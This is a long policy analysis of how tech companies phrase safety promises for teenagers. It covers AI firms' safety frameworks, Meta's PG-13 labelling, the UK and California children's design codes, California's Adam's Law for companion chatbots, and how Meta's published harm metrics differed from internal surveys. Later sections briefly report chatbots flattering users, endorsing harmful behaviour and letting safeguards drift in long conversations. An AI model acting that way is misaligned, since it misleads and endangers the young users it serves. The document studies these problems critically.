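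One of the 30 questions was about "protecting children", which the researchers singled out as too vague to judge properly. It could cover measures as different as blocking AI-generated abuse images and watching how young children use a chatbot. The researchers decided to give credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can therefore get full marks on this question while leaving a serious danger to children in place.

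Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want each commitment to be addressed to the companies it suits, with public reporting on what was done, for example six months after signing. The template's fields for metric, threshold, users and publication serve much the same purposes for a consumer product.

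The next round of promises was more specific about consequences. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each company would use its framework to define when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". If it could not keep the risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This resembles a real commitment because it includes a threshold and a consequence, but each company could choose its own threshold.

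The companies delivered unevenly. In late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some of them from companies that had signed up after the summit. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anyone could check this part of the promise because companies had committed to publishing a document by a set date.

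It was harder to hold companies to what their frameworks said. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

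Two revisions show how a few words can make a promise uncheckable. In February 2025, xAI's framework described what the company "would" do, including having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version mostly used "may" and contained no commitment to outside testing of safeguards. Google DeepMind originally set one threshold at a model that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later changed this to a substantial speed-up over "historical rates", which removed both the number and the baseline period. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that either company may have changed its document without changing its practice.

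A company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by matching the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. Companies have since updated their frameworks, but *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still found that some lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

The latest such promise is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could turn away every outside tester by saying that testing was not appropriate, without contradicting this wording. Another passage, on complying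 with standards that national authorities set or recognise, mentions independent evaluation without that qualification, so the promise could become firmer if governments adopt such standards. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth, and that it set no shared limits on risk.

### Why companies want flexible wording

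Anthropic has given the fullest public account of why a company would abandon a firm promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and divided its safeguards into those it would maintain alone and those it recommended for the whole industry.

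Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

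In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that a strict threshold can tempt a company not to admit having reached it. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They also report that the old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

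Anthropic has replaced the pledge with safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and now reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcome the extra information but note that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

The law may also encourage vagueness. California can now fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. Because each precise commitment could lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer would prefer words like "may".

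These reasons only partly excuse a vague promise about a chatbot for teenagers. The argument from uncertain science is strong for biological weapons, because nobody can safely run the real test. It is weak for self-harm, because the harmful event is the chatbot's reply, and testers can generate and read thousands of conversations. It has more force for emotional dependence, which researchers don't yet know how to measure well. The argument from competition is also weaker here. A stricter chatbot may lose some teenagers to laxer ones, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warns, but a company can stop its own product from explaining how to self-harm without its rivals' help.

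A company that is unsure of its numbers can still make a firm promise about how it will change them. Anthropic's practice is a useful model. It keeps a public list of dated versions of its policy, many with a marked-up copy of the changes, and it explained the February revision at length. Readers could see what Anthropic had removed and judge its reasons. If a company also gave 60 days' notice, parents would have time to act before a weaker version took effect.

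### Borrowing a label from somebody else

A company can also try to define "safe" more clearly by borrowing a standard that people already know. On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" the PG-13 film rating, and it applied the same comparison to its AI products. TechRepublic's *Instagram Adds PG-13 Filters to Boost Teen Safety* quoted Meta as saying it wanted to align its policies more closely with an independent standard. This aim is sensible because parents know roughly what a PG-13 film contains, and few will read a content policy.

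The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the Hollywood trade group that owns the rating, objected the same day. Two weeks later it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the company separate both its teen accounts and its "AI tools" from the rating system, Sentinel Colorado reported. The MPA called the claimed alignment "literally false and highly misleading" because Meta's automated systems don't follow the process that produces a film rating, according to Reuters' *Motion Picture Association demands Meta drop PG-13 label from Instagram teen filters* (2025). In that process, a board of parents watches each film in full and gives it the rating they think most American parents would choose.

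In December, Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on March 31, 2026. The MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to use "PG-13" much less from April 15 and to add a disclaimer. The disclaimer states that the MPA neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram and that "the experience may not be exactly the same" as with a film. Meta said its underlying content policies were not changing.

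The settlement made Meta's description more accurate but gave parents less to check. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (April 2026) describes a "goal" that teenagers will see content similar to what they would see in an age-appropriate film. The original version also allowed exceptions. Shibu, a reporter at *Entrepreneur*, quoted Instagram's statement that teenagers might occasionally see suggestive content or hear strong language and that it would keep such cases "as rare as possible", but the statement gave no figure.

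The MPA was protecting its trademark and parents' trust in its ratings, so the dispute did not address what teenagers were seeing. Meta could have tested that without using the rating. It could have published its criteria, promised that a panel of parents would judge no more than, say, 1 in 200 posts unsuitable, and then given the panel a random sample of the posts shown to teen accounts. For its chatbot, the panel could have read whole conversations.

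## Promising a design feature, a procedure or a result

A company that promises that a panel of parents would judge no more than 1 in 200 posts unsuitable is promising a result. Companies more often promise a feature, such as notifications that stay off, or a procedure, such as a risk assessment before launch. All three can be commitments, but they differ in how hard they are to check, how easily a company can keep to the wording without helping anyone, and how closely they match what parents care about.

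| Promise | Example for the invented chatbot | Cost of checking | How a company could game it | Closeness to what parents care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Notifications are off for under-18s | A few days with a test account | Ship the feature but make it useless or easy to get round | Depends on whether the feature works |
| Procedure | The company assesses risks to teenagers before each release | Low with access to the records, prohibitive without | Write a long document and change nothing | Furthest |
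| Result | The chatbot encourages or assists self-harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations | About 3,000 conversations, plus people to score them | Pick easy conversations, or train the chatbot on the test | Closest |

Promises about design features are easy to check. If a company promises not to send notifications to teenagers, one notification to a teenager's test account is enough to show that it broke the promise, and no statistics are needed. But parents mostly want notifications off to help their teenager sleep, and the teenager may stay up chatting without being prompted.

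A procedure makes a company look for problems, but following it doesn't prove that the company has prevented them. The company could assess the risk of self-harm carefully, conclude that it was high and launch anyway. For a serious risk, it makes sense to promise a design feature, a procedure and a result. The invented company could promise a crisis-line button on every screen, outside testing before each release, and a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

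### The UK Children's Code

Governments that regulate products for children have mostly required features and procedures. The main precedent is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, has applied since September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, including services aimed at adults. It governs how companies use children's personal data, so it applies more easily to a chatbot's memory and settings than to its replies. A company that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the law, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether it has.

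The code has 15 standards. Sorted by how a checker would mostly have to test them, they fall out roughly like this.

| Method | Standards |
|---|---|
| Looking at the product | Default settings; geolocation; profiling; parental controls; online tools for exercising rights |
| Inspecting records or data flows | Data protection impact assessments; data minimisation; data sharing; upholding the company's own policies and community standards; connected toys and devices |
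| Judgement | Best interests of the child; detrimental use of data; age-appropriate application; transparency; nudge techniques |

The standard on default settings requires high privacy unless the company has a compelling reason for a different default. A tester can open an account as a 13-year-old and read the settings screen, but that shows only that the location switch is off. Finding out whether the company has stopped collecting location data takes a technical inspection.

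The phrase "best interests of the child" comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. To apply it, companies have to weigh a child's safety, health, privacy, play and access to information. Suppose a chatbot remembers that a 15-year-old once had an eating disorder. The memory could help the chatbot avoid giving her dieting tips, but it could also make her feel that the chatbot understands her better than her friends do. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

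The impact assessment is the code's main procedure. Before launch, a company has to describe what data it will collect and why, consult children and parents where it can, identify the risks to children of different ages, and record what it will do about them. The ICO can demand to see the assessment, but the company doesn't have to publish it, so a parent can rarely tell whether it was thorough.

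Companies made many changes to protect children around the time the code took effect. In the summer of 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for under-18s, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and Instagram began making younger teenagers' new accounts private. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*, Wood (2024), a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, counted 128 child-safety and privacy changes by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, including 42 in 2021, the most in any year. The timing suggests that the code had an effect, though American legislators were also pressing the same companies that year.

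The ICO's own checks were less favourable. In 2024, nearly three years after the code's deadline, it reviewed how 34 social-media and video platforms signed children up. It questioned 11 of them about default privacy settings, location or age assurance, which are among the easier parts of the code to check.

### Checking 47 Instagram features one by one

Wood's count relied on company announcements. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director who had run its "Protect and Care" team, tested the features. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which Fairplay and several other groups published in September 2025, compares what Meta had promised about Instagram with what the testers found.

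Meta's website listed 53 tools for protecting teenagers and supporting their parents, and the testers evaluated 47 of them. According to Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, Béjar did the first round in March 2025 using test accounts. In June and July, Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the results. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reported that the accounts imitated a teenager, a parent and a malicious adult. The malicious adult account was needed to test tools that are supposed to keep strangers away from teenagers.

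The testers rated 30 of the 47 tools red because they no longer existed or didn't work. Nine got yellow because they reduced harm but had limitations, and eight got green because they worked fully. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity that helped publish the report, adds in *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* that some of Instagram's other features worked against the safety tools. For example, the search box completed teenagers' searches with terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

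Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. It also said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. The report had tested features, but Meta replied with a claim about results and gave no figures in its statement that would let anyone check it.

The 64% figure needs careful reading because it gives every tool equal weight, although a block on messages from strangers matters more than a reminder to take a break. Rating a tool "ineffective" also involves judgement, unlike checking whether it exists, and the groups behind the report were already campaigning against Meta. But Meta wrote the list of tools, so the testers could not have sought out its weakest spots. The ratings also let Meta answer tool by tool, which it could not have done if the report had only called Instagram unsafe.

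Researchers later tested 86 advertised child-safety features on four platforms and classed 51 of them, or about 60%, as failures. According to their account, published by the Social Science Research Council, they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Usability matters for chatbots too. If a company puts its quiet-hours control five menus deep, it has kept a promise to provide one, but few parents will find it.

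### What the courts left of California's design code

In 2022 California passed a design code modelled on the UK's, as Courthouse News' *Internet trade group wins new injunction against California's kids privacy law* (2025) noted. The code applies to businesses whose online services under-18s are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment. A district judge blocked the whole law in 2023 and again in 2025, and both times the federal appeals court for the western states narrowed the order.

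In 2024 the appeals court kept the block on the impact assessment, which required companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The judges thought this forced companies to give opinions about content and so probably violated the First Amendment. The impact assessment, the central procedure in the UK code, therefore has no force in California.

Vagueness was the deciding issue in the second appeal, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). On March 12, the Ninth Circuit continued to block four limits on companies' use of children's data and a ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into a choice. Several of these rules depended on whether something was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. California gave clear examples, such as using a child's data to recommend tobacco. The court replied that the hard cases were things like "sleep loss, distraction,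 or hurt feelings", and that the law seemed to count harm to any single child.

"Best interests of children" failed for a related reason. The design code required a company to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. California pointed out that family courts use the phrase every day, but a family judge applies it to one child, after hearing evidence about that child.

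Both phrases describe a result but not how to measure it. A stated figure, such as 1 in 1,000 test conversations, would remove much of the vagueness, although a state that imposed one might still face a free-speech challenge. A company avoids both problems by choosing and publishing its own figure.

Most of the surviving duties concern design features. Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) lists high-privacy default settings, a signal to children when an adult is monitoring them, and limits on collecting their precise location. Companies must also estimate users' ages or give everybody the children's protections. NetChoice never challenged most of these rules individually, so their survival doesn't necessarily mean the courts approved them. A note from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate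 Design Code Are Effective* (2026), says NetChoice now appears to argue that the default-settings rule is also blocked, because the rule's exception mentions the "best interests" of children.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the law's requirement that companies enforce the policies they publish is still blocked. If it takes effect, breaking a promise in a safety policy could be a violation. Marmor thinks it is still blocked, because the district judge blocked it and the state didn't appeal that part. The law firm Wiley, in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), lists it among the duties that could take effect. The ruling gives some support to each reading, because it lifts the injunction except for the data and dark-pattern rules but discusses only the provisions that California appealed.

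The decision took effect on April 3, 2026, and by June the case was back before the district judge, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Both sides claim to be winning. NetChoice (2026) says five of the six provisions it contested on appeal are still blocked and wants the rest struck down permanently. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, advises legislators to write rules about features and to either define "best interests" or leave the term out. Johnson is an adviser to Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California, but the advice fits what the court did.

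### What Adam's Law requires of a chatbot

California signed Adam's Law six months after that ruling. The statute (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) doesn't use the phrase "best interests". Where it covers emotional harm, the harm must be severe and foreseeable, and is judged by its effect on "a reasonable child", which partly addresses the court's concern about any single child. The main product rules take effect on July 1, 2027. They require certain features and a procedure, and they list behaviours that companies must try to prevent.

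The procedure is a risk assessment, which a company must carry out before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The company must summarise its evaluations of each kind of harm the law covers: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any tests of its own. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

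This is more demanding than a general duty to think about safety, because a company can't complete the document without addressing each harm. But the law sets no score a chatbot must reach, and the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. The public gets a "high-level description" of the safeguards, though outside auditors will later see more. NetChoice or another challenger might attack the assessment with the argument that defeated the design code's version. California could answer that this assessment concerns the behaviour of a company's own product, not all the content a child might see online.

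The features are default settings for under-18s that only a parent who has linked an account can change. The chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into the next, and it must not send push notifications. A child can chat for up to one hour in a continuous session and up to two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can return to a stored conversation, provided the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also appears to let a company turn memory on for them by default if it has "effective guardrails" to stop its safety measures from degrading. Checking compliance for this group would then require judging whether the guardrails are effective, rather than just seeing whether memory is off by default.

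The law then lists 14 kinds of behaviour. The table below ranks the defaults and some of these behaviours from easiest to check to most open to argument.

| Rule | How a tester could check it | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per session, two hours per day | Keep chatting and watch the clock | How long a break must last before a new session starts |
| No push notifications | Leave a test account idle for a few days | Very little |
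| No memory between conversations | Mention an invented event, then ask about it the next day | Whether the detail was a user preference, which the chatbot may keep |
| No claim to be human, sentient or capable of emotion | Ask in many different ways | Whether "I'm so happy for you" counts |
| No encouragement of self-harm, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Score a large set of conversations | Borderline replies, such as a sad poem about cutting |
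| No romantic interest in the child | Score a large set of conversations | Love stories and role-play |
| No encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Simulate a relationship over several weeks | Whether "you can always talk to me" is kindness or encouragement |
| No "excessive praise or flattery" | Compare the chatbot's replies to good and bad work | How much praise the work deserved |

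The flattery rule was harder to apply in draft. The June version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), banned "excessively sycophantic" replies. A checker would have had to establish that a reply validated the user mainly to increase engagement and was likely to impair the user's autonomy. Under the final text, the test is whether the praise is "disproportionate to the context", so a checker can work from the conversation alone.

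That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but a company could narrow it. It could have a group of teachers grade 300 essays by 14-year-olds, submit the essays to the chatbot, and promise that the chatbot would call no more than 1 in 20 of the ones the teachers graded poor excellent. People could still dispute the teachers' grades, but they would be arguing about particular essays and a particular number.

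For all 14 items, the law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour but doesn't state an acceptable failure rate. If a tester finds one reply that encourages self-harm, the company can say that its filters were reasonable and that no filter is perfect. If the chatbot fails in 1 conversation out of 50, a court would probably want to know what filters were available, what they cost and what other companies achieved. The legislature had some excuse for omitting a rate, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable one. The invented company's figure of 1 in 1,000 supplies the missing rate. A published figure could also help a court decide what was reasonable when someone sues over a violation.

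### The argument over copying social-media rules

ITIF argues that legislators are reusing an approach that failed with social media. It calls time limits blunt, says they take decisions away from parents, and expects children to get round them by opening extra accounts or borrowing someone else's. It also thinks the limits assume that chatbots are addictive, which in its view research does not support. It criticizes the draft wording on flattery in Adam's Law and similar bills, arguing that one user may hear "please" and "thank you" as politeness and another as sycophancy, and that users tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots anyway.

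Industry groups raised more practical objections. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, another trade group, complained that it overlapped with the state's 2025 chatbot law, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

The legislators who wrote the bill draw the opposite lesson from social media. In *A Victory for Children*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla said California was acting to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. His parents supported the bill, saying that companies had released chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections". The bill passed the Senate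 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

Part of ITIF's case is weaker against the final law, because ITIF wants parents to have controls over time and other features, and Adam's Law lets parents change every default. The remaining dispute is mostly about what the defaults should be and what happens to teenagers whose parents never link an account. If a chatbot counts as a companion, a 17-year-old with uninterested parents can't use it for more than two hours a day, even for homework. ITIF also says most platforms already offer parental controls, but the Instagram test is a reason not to assume that listed controls work.

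The argument about flattery is weaker than it looks. ITIF itself cites research by Anthropic that classed 9% of its chatbot's answers as sycophantic, and Anthropic needed a working definition to produce that number. The argument also gains little from the fact that users like flattery. The committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering exchange left participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users came to trust such chatbots more. If people enjoy the replies that mislead them, companies have a commercial reason to keep producing those replies.

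Time limits on chatbots also have a justification that time limits on social media lack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), on a federal bill with similar limits, says that prolonged conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift". This is the problem Common Sense Media described to the Senate, in which safeguards weaken as a chat grows longer. But a one-hour limit is a rough way to deal with drift. A fast typist can send more than a hundred messages in an hour, and a teenager who returns to the same long conversation after a break may find the safeguards as weak as before. A cap on the number of messages in one conversation would address drift more directly and would be just as easy to check.

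ITIF's legal warning deserves more attention. On February 27, 2026, a federal court blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social-media service, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Loeb & Loeb reports that Virginia has appealed. Virginia's law also let parents change the limit, so California can't count on parental consent to save its own law. California may have a better chance in the appeals court that covers it, which has allowed the state to enforce a rule that social-media companies set minors' accounts to private by default. That rule only restricts who can see a teenager's posts, though, while a time limit cuts off the conversation altogether.

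## What insider disclosures show about choosing what to count

A company that promises a result has to choose what to count, and a correct count can still mislead. The best evidence comes from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Two insiders, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, revealed internal figures that looked far worse than the ones the company published. The published figures appear to have been accurate, but they didn't measure what most people would assume.

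### The hate speech that software found first

In 2018 Facebook began reporting regularly on how it enforced its rules. One figure was the proactive rate, the share of content Facebook took action on that it had found before any user reported it. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) put the rate for hate speech at 23.6% in late 2017 and about 95% in 2020. A year later it was over 97%.

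Haugen, a data scientist, copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. One complaint cited an internal estimate that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, a figure that the employee who wrote the estimate considered optimistic.

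Other employees had made similar estimates based on views. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries *Wall Street Journal* reporting, quotes a senior engineer who calculated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of hate speech views. The engineer doubted that Facebook could exceed 10–20% without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

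A proactive rate of 97% is compatible with all of these estimates because the denominators differ. The proactive rate is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, while the internal estimates are shares of all the hate speech on the platform, including what nobody caught. A company that removed only one hateful post all year could report a proactive rate of 100% if its software found that post.

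People easily confuse the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), carrying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. The proactive rate measures something slightly different, and a listener could have thought Facebook removes 94% of all hate speech.

Facebook replied that its critics were looking at the wrong number. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Rosen wanted the public to judge Facebook by prevalence, which the company defines as the share of all content views that show rule-breaking content. For hate speech, this was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. Rosen added that Facebook shows a post to fewer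 people when its software flags it as only a possible violation, which a count of deletions leaves out. That is a fair point, but the 97% proactive rate is still not evidence that little hate speech remained.

The leaked documents also showed that the proactive rate had risen partly because, around 2019, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the software look more successful in the published statistics.

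### The same posts measured four ways

On a hypothetical platform, users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The platform removes 50 of the harmful posts, and its software found 48 of those before anyone complained.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 48 ÷ 50 | 96% |
| Removal rate | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a teenager who sees 700 posts a week meets at least one harmful post | 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ | About 50% |

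For simplicity, prevalence here is a share of posts. It equals the share of views if every post gets the same number of views. Leaving out the 50 removed posts barely changes it. The last row uses the same calculation as the earlier example of a teenager trying ten times to get past a 99% filter.

The platform could advertise the 96%, a critic could say that half of its teenage users encounter something harmful every week, and both claims would be true. The platform could raise its figure to 100% by ignoring complaints. It would lose the two removals that began with a user, so the remaining 48 would all have begun with software, but the removal rate would fall to 4.8%.

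The 50% figure assumes that the posts are independent draws. Real feeds show people more of what they have already lingered on, so harmful posts tend to cluster among some users. If all the harmful views went to 1% of teenagers, each of them would see about 70 harmful posts a week and the rest would see none, but prevalence would still be 0.1%.

### What teenagers said had happened to them

Béjar's evidence is about the weakness of prevalence, the figure Facebook preferred. He left the company in 2015 and returned to Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. There he worked with a team that ran a survey called the "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework" (BEEF). He emailed the results to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and described them to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023.

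Internal slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe the survey's design. In late June and early July 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem. Each person got five randomly chosen questions, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" They could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no. The Record gave the sample size as a garbled number that was probably 238,000, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reported 270,000 responses. On either figure, each question reached more than 50,000 people on average.

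The next table lists some of the survey answers next to the prevalence figures for the last quarter of 2021 in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). The survey figures for nudity and self-harm come from a court deposition by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, reported by Reuters in *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen, 2026). They appear to be from the same survey, since the wording matches.

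| Problem | Published share of Instagram views | What 13- to 15-year-olds reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05–0.06% | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls were targets in the past week |
| Nudity | 0.02–0.03% | 19% had seen unwanted nude images |
| Suicide and self-harm | At most 0.05% | About 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to |
| Unwanted sexual advances | No figure | 13% received one in the past week |

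The arithmetic from the invented platform explains part of the gap. With a prevalence of 0.055%, someone who sees 700 posts a week has a 32% chance of seeing at least one that counts as bullying. In the survey, 31% of users aged 22 to 26 said they had seen somebody bullied in the past week. The close match is a coincidence, because the 700 is invented, but the calculation shows that many people can see bullying even when it makes up a tiny share of views.

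The two measures also count different things. Prevalence covers only content that breaks Meta's rules. For bullying, it also leaves out every case that a reviewer could recognise only with more information, such as a report from the target, as Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021) explained in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* when Meta first published the figure. In an email he released in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Béjar (2023) described a comment on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars: "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her badly but broke no rule. During his first period at Facebook, researchers had found that the content looked harmless to an outsider in half of the cases teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences.

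Some harms had no published figure. Meta's report covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, but unwanted sexual advances were not among them. Users who had received an advance said it came through private messages 69% of the time.

A company can also change prevalence by changing its rules, since content that no longer breaks a rule isn't counted. Meta loosened its rules on hate speech in early 2025. In its first report afterwards, it said prevalence had "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas", although Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted increases in violent content and in bullying and harassment. After such a change, readers can't compare the new figures with the old ones unless the company scores one sample of posts under both sets of rules.

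The accounting firm EY examined the late-2021 figures and found that Meta had calculated them fairly by its own criteria. It gave no opinion on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled the posts correctly, or on the rules themselves.

### How far to trust the survey

In a *Wall Street Journal* article that afridaynews (2023) reposted, Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that the surveys and the prevalence figures conflicted, and objected that the survey had not defined "unwanted advances" precisely. After Béjar's testimony, Meta said in a statement carried by Fortune (2023) that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to new features, such as warnings on hurtful comments. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in the deposition and said that Meta generally does not share their results.

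Stone was right that both sets of numbers can be true. Mosseri's criticism is harder to accept, because Meta's own researchers relied on such surveys to find out whether safety features worked. Instagram sent BEEF both to ordinary users and to a holdout group, whose app lacked the well-being team's recent changes. Ordinary users were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violence, which suggests that at least some of the team's changes were helping. The researchers also tried to limit errors from faulty memory by offering the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago", so that people would be less tempted to report an older incident as recent.

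The survey has weaknesses, which affect its best-known figure most. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) reports that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience every week, that only 1% of them reported the content, and that 2% of those who did got it taken down. But the survey's 22 problems included seeing too many ads, seeing too many political posts and having the app crash, so 51% is not a rate of harm. It also understates the share of users who had any of the 22 problems, because Instagram asked each person about only five.

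Béjar's email to Zuckerberg included a percentage with the wrong denominator. He wrote that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, a figure from company researchers, who later corrected it to 13%. The 24.4% was a share of only those teenagers who had reported at least one problem. They made up 54.1% of the age group, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13.2%. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because Instagram asked people's age last and about a third of respondents didn't reach that question.

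Even so, 13% is not a small number, and no published figure would have led a parent to expect it. Béjar wanted the law to require companies to publish survey results like these every quarter, as they do their earnings. He also proposed that 90% of teenagers should agree that if something bad happens, they know what to do and it helps, with a penalty for companies that missed this target. That would be a proper commitment, though it wouldn't measure how often teenagers need help.

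Outsiders can run experience surveys without a company's permission. Revealing Reality (2025), a British research firm, surveyed 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 at 20 schools and found that 37% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on social media in the past week. The survey finished just before platforms' new duties to protect children took effect under the UK's Online Safety Act. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026) published a second wave, covering 1,825 children at 21 schools, so results from before and after the change can be compared. These surveys can't establish what a platform showed each child, and only the company can match answers to its own records.

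### Six ways to count a chatbot's failures

Chatbot companies face the same choice of denominator. In the earlier example, the invented chatbot failed in 100 of the 200,000 conversations about self-harm that teenagers had with it in a month. Suppose that 40,000 teenagers took part, that the chatbot averaged 20 replies per conversation, and that each failure was a single reply to a different teenager. The company could report a failure in 1 of every 40,000 replies, 1 of every 2,000 conversations or 1 of every 400 teenagers. If the monthly risk stayed the same, about 3% of those teenagers would get at least one failed reply within a year.

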